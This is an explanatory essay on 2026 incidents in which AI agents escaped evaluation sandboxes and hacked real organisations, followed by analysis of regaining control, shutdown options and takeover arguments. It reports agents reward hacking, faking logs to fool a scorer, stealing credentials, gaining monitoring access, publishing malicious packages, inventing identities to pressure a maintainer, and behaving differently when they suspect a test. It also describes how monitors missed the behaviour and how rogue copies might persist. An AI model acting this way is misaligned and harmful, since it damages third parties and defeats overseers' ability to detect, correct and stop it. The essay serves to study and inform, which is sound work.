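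*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the new board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

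On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents extracted secrets from the company's servers and began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked four other services.

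The attack slowed partly by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, where on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

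Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests only after another security alert on 19 July. They linked the intrusion to their own agents on 20 July, and the company disclosed this on 21 July.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

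The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enormous reasoning budgets. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board. Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely later. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

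Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check *how* they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 gave the scorer as one of their reasons and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts.

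OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents' reward hacking was aimed at a scorer that didn't exist. The attack gained them nothing, because they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Another paused after writing that it should not harm real systems, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents could influence one another only because they had found unauthorised ways to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this habit to training in which agents cooperate through an approved tool. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewards them for stopping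 safely when a task is broken.

Some agents still showed restraint, but inconsistently. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, although agents on the same board were by then trying stolen credentials. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

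### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI ran the test with several safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. The agents had neither the filters that block dangerous hacking requests nor the instructions that accompany OpenAI's commercial products. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI describes such measures as reducing misalignment when they may only suppress its symptoms. The objection is fair, since the same models without those instructions behaved as they did in July.

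Chain-of-thought monitoring was missing too. OpenAI states that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", but that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their hacking. But OpenAI had tuned the monitors used in its review to recognise this kind of behaviour after seeing it, so their success is weaker evidence of how well they would detect something new.

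People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem three times before the attack. The team that noticed the message board in May did not get its significance across to the people who handled the July outage. The on-call staff in June knew about the board and let the test continue. The July responders found the administrator access and treated it mainly as a security flaw to repair. A model with better aims might never have attacked, but OpenAI could have stopped this one by putting the three observations together.

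The incident is better evidence of how containment fails than of why developers neglect it. OpenAI resumed testing a day after rebuilding the service, but it has not said that competition influenced that decision, and a company without rivals might also have assumed that a repaired service was safe.

### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw came from the last week of that period. They could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did to OpenAI's network after 13 July. They had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

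OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed the investigators to quote no more than 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and they acknowledge not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

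The volume of evidence was a more unusual difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on other AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied.

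Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because at least 96 of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding things from people, although one described malicious code submitted to Hugging Face as a harmless diagnostic.

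These limits affect some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages are based on a large dump of the board, and OpenAI's report supports the general sequence of events. The classifications of motives are less reliable because an AI system made them and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reported a fourth in September, from a run in January that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

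All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that employees of a fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. The package did not exist, and the model published a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Publishing it took a long time because the model needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for money to buy a phone number. Fifteen real systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

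Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

It changed its mind after experimenting on the record of the run. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of the evidence. The model could recognise the real internet, but once it had settled on a plan, it interpreted almost everything as part of the exercise. A reminder to stay within the permitted targets made the model stop 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three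 turns earlier.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It also concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The same mistake can cause automated monitors to fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. OpenAI's confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore best justified for agents that write plainly about what they are doing.

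In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the system as real. Anthropic first took this as a sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

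### Cases elsewhere

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI had its own incident. Between 25 and 28 July, it did 122 runs of two hacking challenges with agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

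*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. This is nevertheless the clearest of the cases in which agents set out to deceive a person. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had not anticipated anything so severe, and described "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

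AISI's case also weakens two easy explanations, configuration error and competitive pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet access was deliberate. AISI is a government body with no product to launch ahead of a rival, so it was not in a race when it failed to contain the agent, although the models it was testing came from companies that are in one.

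Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). One company's carelessness can't fully explain incidents affecting so many organisations.

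The table compares the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

| System | What its instructions or setup were | What it did | Concealment | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Break into one program through one specified flaw | Left the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Faked some records to fool a scorer; rarely tried to mislead people | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; an alert at OpenAI led to its source |
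| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag in a simulation without internet access | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | None found | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | Attacked a real company and took data | None found | The same search |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | Broke into a real system, then stopped | None found | The same search |
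| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | None found | Anthropic was gathering records for METR |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Solve hacking challenges with open internet access | Tried to get malicious code into a public project, among other actions | Invented online identities | AISI identified it during routine testing |

People noticed these incidents late. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic did not notice the January case for about seven months. Hugging Face detected its intruder but was dealing with hundreds of agents at once.

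### A takeover attempt or cheating in a test

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Considerable evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents gained control of part of the network they ran on, and they regained internet access within days of a repair. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to gain administrator access again, so removing the first group of agents would not have ended the problem.

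Dubach is more sceptical in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writing that the 17,600 agent actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI". He separates what the models did from what their surroundings allowed. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and given them tasks that may have had no solution. The agents' messages were overwhelmingly about passing the test. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incident would almost certainly count as a deviation rather than loss of control, because the known damage was limited and staff could stop the agents once they decided to.

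The evidence better supports the sceptical reading of the agents' motives. Neither company's findings show a model pursuing power for its own sake. Some of OpenAI's agents even accepted what they called "permadeath", running experiments that would probably end their own work so that others could learn how to cheat. A system with a general urge to survive would be very unlikely to do that.

The argument that wrong aims lead to danger does not require an AI system to value survival for its own sake. Like Omohundro's chess robot, OpenAI's agents had a narrow goal, in their case a passing score. They acquired credentials, internet access and control of other people's servers because those seemed useful for reaching it. They also treated their own survival as a means to that goal, and gave it up when it no longer seemed to help. This is roughly what the theory predicts, and the systems involved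 were still fairly easy to switch off.

Better test security would help more with some of these incidents than others. Anthropic thinks its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI can fix those flaws and add independent barriers, but more capable agents will also be better at finding new flaws.

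Willison suspected in early August that the reward-driven training of a new model was the main cause of what went wrong. OpenAI's later report partly supports this. The July attack took place during testing, but the agents' habits of probing their surroundings and leaving each other messages had developed during training. Better sandboxes would contain those habits without removing them.

The message board is another reason not to treat runs as independent when estimating risk. At OpenAI, one agent posted 14 working credentials that hundreds of others could use. If agents can communicate, the developer has to worry about the most successful agent in the group.

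### Newer models and the tests they recognise

Later models have done better in tests based on these incidents. Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 after testing it in a deliberately weakened sandbox. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two tests measure different things, so their figures can't be combined into one trend, but both show a large improvement. At the 3.1% rate, 10,000 similar runs would still produce about 310 violations, and OpenAI launched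 tens of thousands of agents in July.

It is harder to know whether the improvement extends beyond tests. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

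A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is, even without the hidden plan of Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it can also look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A score from this test can't show whether they would have stopped if the targets had been real or made the same mistake as Mythos 5, which attacked real companies while describing them as part of a simulation.

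Researchers can learn more by changing the evidence a model sees and watching what it does. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, rerunning the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But the share of reruns in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

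## Whether control can be regained once it is lost

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on other companies' machines, but the models behind them never left OpenAI's computers. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in his 2026 essay *on the loose* that somebody could have unplugged those computers as a last resort. He therefore calls the agents rogue but not sovereign. A sovereign agent would pay for its own computing and run in many places at once, so unplugging the computers in one place would not stop it.

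A loss of control stays limited as long as the system depends on something that people can switch off and manage without. The loss can become permanent if the system no longer needs any particular owner's computers, or if people come to depend on it so heavily that they won't turn it off. To recover, people have to notice the problem, locate the system, cut it off and remove any remaining copies.

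### Noticing

The developer is usually best placed to notice, because it holds the records of what its models do. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its own agents.

Bollinger and colleagues studied what outsiders could detect from public information. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, they identified 12 kinds of trace and gave priority to three methods:

- Collecting conversations that users post publicly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
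- Watching for systems that make unexpected outside connections or copy themselves between cloud services.
- Comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

The interviewees also thought it suspicious when a system applies great sophistication to a trivial goal. The July agents did this when they broke into a company to cheat on a test.

Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for signs of a loss of control is at the companies that run advanced models for customers. An agent that is based elsewhere but relies on their models has to send each step of its reasoning to one of these few providers, so unusual traffic could reveal it. This would not have exposed the July agents, because their models ran inside OpenAI, and it would not expose an agent that runs on its own hardware. They accept that public information can't reveal a loss of control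 in real time or with high confidence, and they had not tested their methods on a confirmed case.

### Locating the system

Investigators then have to find out which computers the system is running on and who is responsible for it. A cloud company can trace an agent to a customer's account, but the account may be stolen.

Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. Most agents would be traceable to a person, and the rest would be registered as having no owner. If an agent committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its money. The scheme would work best against agents that need legitimate services, and less well against those that use other people's credentials. Ball says nobody is close to building it.

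A stray copy of the model is also harder to find than the place where the developer trained it. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that even a war between smaller powers could make an uncontrolled system still harder to observe, attribute and stop, though they consider this the most speculative part of their study.

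### Cutting it off

A developer can stop programs on its own machines and cancel their credentials. A cloud company can suspend an account, a network operator can block traffic and an electricity company can cut the power. These measures all work today, but each organisation can act only on equipment it controls. Stopping a system spread across ten providers in six countries would require all of them to act at about the same time, or the system could restart from any that had not yet acted.

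The system may also have gained access to the tools that people would use against it. The July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, though they did not use them to prevent a shutdown. Some infrastructure also has no central operator. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that run on decentralised networks and hold their own cryptographic keys, so nobody has the authority to override them. People still own the computers in such a network, but a great many owners would have to agree to disconnect them.

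### Removing the remaining copies

A model is a file, and the largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Barnett notes that ordinary training already puts copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions. Nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous autonomous model almost impossible to reverse.

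Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. They have a 90% chance of finding all of them if there are 10 copies, 37% if there are 100, and less than 0.01% if there are 1,000.

Barnett is mainly concerned with governments that want proof of deletion from their rivals, which is a higher standard than regaining control requires. A stored file does nothing until somebody runs it, so people could regain control without destroying every file if they stopped all the running copies and kept anyone from starting new ones. Whether they could do that depends on how well the running copies can support themselves.

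### What a system would need to survive alone

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an agent to need no human sponsor. Its expected income must at least cover its costs, including computing, storage and failed attempts. It must also create new copies faster than people remove the old ones.

Small differences between the rate at which copies spread and the rate at which defenders remove them have large effects. Suppose there are 1,000 running copies, and each starts a new one every ten days on average. If defenders remove 8% of the copies each day, the population doubles in about 35 days. If they remove 12%, it halves in 35 days, but takes nearly a year to fall to a single copy. If they remove 20%, it falls to a single copy in about ten weeks. The decline would probably slow towards the end, because the last copies would be the best hidden.

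Money would constrain an AI system operating outside human control. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large language model needs expensive computing for as long as it operates. Ball expects independent agents to compete for online freelance work and drive the pay down to subsistence level. Crime might pay better. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose maker puts its running cost at roughly a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would earn only slightly more than it spent.

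An AI agent outside human control would face other obstacles. Websites check identities and ban automated accounts, and fraudsters can trick agents into sending them money. The agent would have to keep adapting as it lost sources of income.

Human helpers could remove many of these obstacles. Agents can already hire people for physical tasks through at least one online platform. An agent with a wealthy sponsor wouldn't need an income. Ball has met people, some of them well resourced, who say they intend to release such agents, and developers can't prevent this by containing their own models.

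### How close current systems are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI agents could not yet operate alone for long periods and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. It found that AI systems had shown they could persist despite attempts to shut them down, but only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

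Part of that judgement is now out of date, because OpenAI's agents regained internet access after losing it in the July incident. But they had OpenAI's computing power throughout and did not try to take their weights elsewhere, so the incident provides little evidence about whether they could have supported themselves.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the only two studies that tested it had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean replication is unlikely. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

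Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported models copying themselves in a chain across machines in different places. To do the same, a leading company's model would still have to steal or recreate its own weights and find enough specialised hardware. Copying therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than it did a year earlier, but nobody has shown that an agent can fund itself for months while people actively try to stop it. Uuk and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly, so the first conclusive evidence could be an actual escape.

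### Measures of last resort

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, governments might consider extreme measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground produce a pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centres might still survive, because a windowless building clad in metal reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold. The power grid would probably suffer more damage, which would weaken people's ability to fight the system. Other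 nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

The government could try to shut down the internet by disabling the systems that route traffic, the systems that translate website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections.

- Stopping the routing would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
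- Twelve organisations run the central servers for website names, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses directly.
- The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest few would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

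Any of these would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. And a shutdown would only isolate the copies. They would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

**Using other software against it.** One proposal is "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the rogue system and deletes it. Vermeer considers these more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative. Software restricted enough to stay under control might be too weak to win, and giving it enough freedom to win might turn it into a second rogue system. The software would have one considerable advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to steal or buy its computing power.

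Vermeer concludes that existing tools for regaining control would probably not be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. The argument is persuasive for a single country improvising a response. It doesn't show that control can never be regained, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He thinks these would usually be better when people know where the system is.

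### Who has to be ready

The law makes developers responsible for some of this preparation. Stix and colleagues report that under California's Senate Bill 53, developers are expected to identify, report and respond to loss-of-control incidents. The EU code requires the companies it covers to assess and mitigate the risk. These duties should help most with noticing a problem early, but they don't give a developer any power over copies of a system running on somebody else's computers.

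*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies another gap, the lack of clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree in advance on who must be told and what happens next, and hold regular drills. Thresholds matter more in a race, because a company that stops work over a false alarm loses time to its rivals. Without a threshold set beforehand, the company has a reason to wait for better evidence, and a spreading system gets harder to remove during the delay.

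Stix and colleagues expect society to reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could be enough to trigger it, even without misalignment. They therefore recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, checking whether its failure would bring down other systems, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

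These precautions also make it easier to decide to switch a system off. If hospital staff have practised working without their AI system for a week, they can manage without it and are less likely to leave it running when it misbehaves.

### Whether escape means disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that people would not necessarily lose power even if recovery failed and AI systems gained a great deal of it. He distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do things, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns power to do things, so showing that people would end up with less requires a further argument.

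Bales considers three ways people could be disempowered. AI systems could dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over them, take away their ability to build good lives, or leave them with no say in how civilisation develops. People might avoid some of these and still suffer another. For example, if AI systems used most of the galaxy and left Earth alone, people could live well but have no influence over the larger civilisation.

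An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. But this requires a middling level of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't dominate people, and an extremely capable one might neither need their work nor be threatened by their resistance. Even within that zone, trade might serve the system better than force, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

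Even if people were too weak to matter to an AI system, it could still take the land, energy and materials they need, as Bales recognises. The danger depends heavily on whether the system's goals are broad, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales and can always absorb more resources. A system whose only goal is to pass one test would have little use for more resources. Many systems with narrow goals could still do serious damage together, a possibility that Bales sets aside. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if some AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue broad goals without limit, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative.

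Some people are more optimistic because powerful species in nature often cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it is easier to swim elsewhere. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI system to avoid people as well as to destroy them, so on this view it doesn't make destruction more likely.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because it draws on species that have survived. People have wiped out others merely by clearing the forests they lived in. Greater ability also doesn't affect every option equally. An AI system that needs Earth's energy can't get it by avoiding Earth, though it might look for energy elsewhere.

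### Bargaining with an AI system

Trade and coexistence also require agreements that both sides can trust. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a bargaining model of war to argue that such agreements would be unusually difficult between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities.

The standard model starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose people and the AI system are dividing resources worth 100, and both believe that the AI system would win a war 60% of the time. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would then leave the AI system with 50 and people with 30. Any agreement that gives the AI system between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

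The agreement can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI system puts its chance of winning at 80%, it will demand at least 70 out of the 100 being divided. If people put the AI system's chance at only 40%, they will demand at least 50 for themselves. The demands add up to at least 120, so no division can satisfy both sides. Goldstein expects mistakes of this kind because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, their reasoning is hard to interpret, and people and AI systems analyse information differently.

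An agreement can also fail when both sides have accurate information, if one is getting stronger. Suppose both expect the AI system's chance of winning to rise from 60% to 90% within a year. By the end of that year, it could insist on at least 80, leaving people with no more than 20. People would do better to fight now, when war is worth 30 to them, unless they could trust the AI system not to use its new strength. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies rapid, discontinuous gains in ability as a source of this problem. An AI system that expected people to reason this way would have reason to hide its abilities or strike first.

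Goldstein discusses letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions as one remedy. Ball similarly opposes a complete ban on independent agents, because agents that can't earn a living legally would have more reason to turn to crime. Both ideas are meant to make peaceful conduct more rewarding than conflict. They would work best if people could still enforce the rules, since a system strong enough to ignore a court or survive the loss of its bank account has much less reason to keep a bargain. If AI systems improve slowly, people might have years to build such institutions and find out whether AI systems respect them. Developers racing to make their systems more capable would shorten that time.

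## How much the developer's intentions matter

If people may never regain control of an AI system after losing it, it seems important that the right people build it. Some developers therefore argue that the most careful of them should reach superintelligence first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disagree. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they argue that it makes no difference whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" win. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

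1. Training determines what an AI system pursues, and the developer's motives are not part of the training.
2. No developer can yet make training produce the aims it wants, or check whether it has.
3. People cannot control a superintelligence that pursues aims they did not intend.
4. Whoever builds a superintelligence with present methods will therefore lose control of it, whatever they wanted it for.

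### Testing the argument

The claim about training is true in a narrow sense. If two developers train a system with the same data, scoring and starting numbers, they get the same system, even if one hopes to cure diseases and the other hopes to conquer its neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from whoever is closest to it. Neither developer can tell what the system pursues by watching it behave well in training because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

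A developer's motives still affect a system's aims indirectly, through the data and scoring the developer chooses. A developer that wants a safe system might spend months removing tasks that the system can solve by cheating, while one that only wants to win might leave them in. OpenAI's training rewarded some agents for cheating, and cheating then became more common.

Most of the disagreement is about whether those choices can be good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected the safety manual for a machine that scientists understood well. AI developers have no such manual, and Yudkowsky and Soares give them "almost no chance of success". The two expect alignment to take a lot of trial and error, but developers can't learn from their first serious error if it is fatal.

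Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument being true, since his company's case for existing depends on it.

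The two sides' underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it is easy, a careful developer might fail 1% of the time and a careless one 3%. If it is nearly impossible, they might fail 98% and 99.9% of the time. In either case, it hardly matters who wins. Good intentions and care make the most difference in between, where a careful developer might fail 20% of the time and a careless one 70%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Anthropic's later models did better in tests based on the 2026 incidents, so developers' work seems to change how present systems behave. That is poor evidence about superintelligence, but it suggests that it is premature to be equally pessimistic about every developer.

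The claim that people can't control a superintelligence with unintended aims also depends on such a system working against them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine objections to this assumption. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power often does little more for a goal than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. A system might do better by specialising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that it could specialise and seek power at the same time.

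The other objection is that a trained system may have no single goal, only a collection of habits triggered by particular circumstances, and so may never pursue anything without limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system this capable could surely plan, and that training may favour power-seeking habits if they are useful. They accept that systems built on habits might be less dangerous, as might systems whose goals have a natural end. A developer that chose to build only systems with limited goals would therefore reduce the risk, although such systems would probably sell less well.

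Even if all the premises hold, they apply only to developers that build the system. A developer that believes the argument can decide not to, and its choice depends partly on what it cares about. Good intentions aren't enough, because a kind developer that underestimates the danger may go ahead when a selfish one that recognizes it would stop.

### What a malicious developer needs

A would-be dictator needs a system that keeps following orders as it becomes more powerful. The developer has to instil that loyalty by training and then verify it, so a malicious developer faces the same control problem as a well-meaning one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably do as it is told.

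It may be easier to make a system obey one person than to make it serve the good of humanity, since that person can say what he wants. Some malicious people also need very little obedience. A partly aligned system might still help somebody commit a single catastrophic act, and a person who wants to release an uncontrollable agent doesn't need it to obey him at all.

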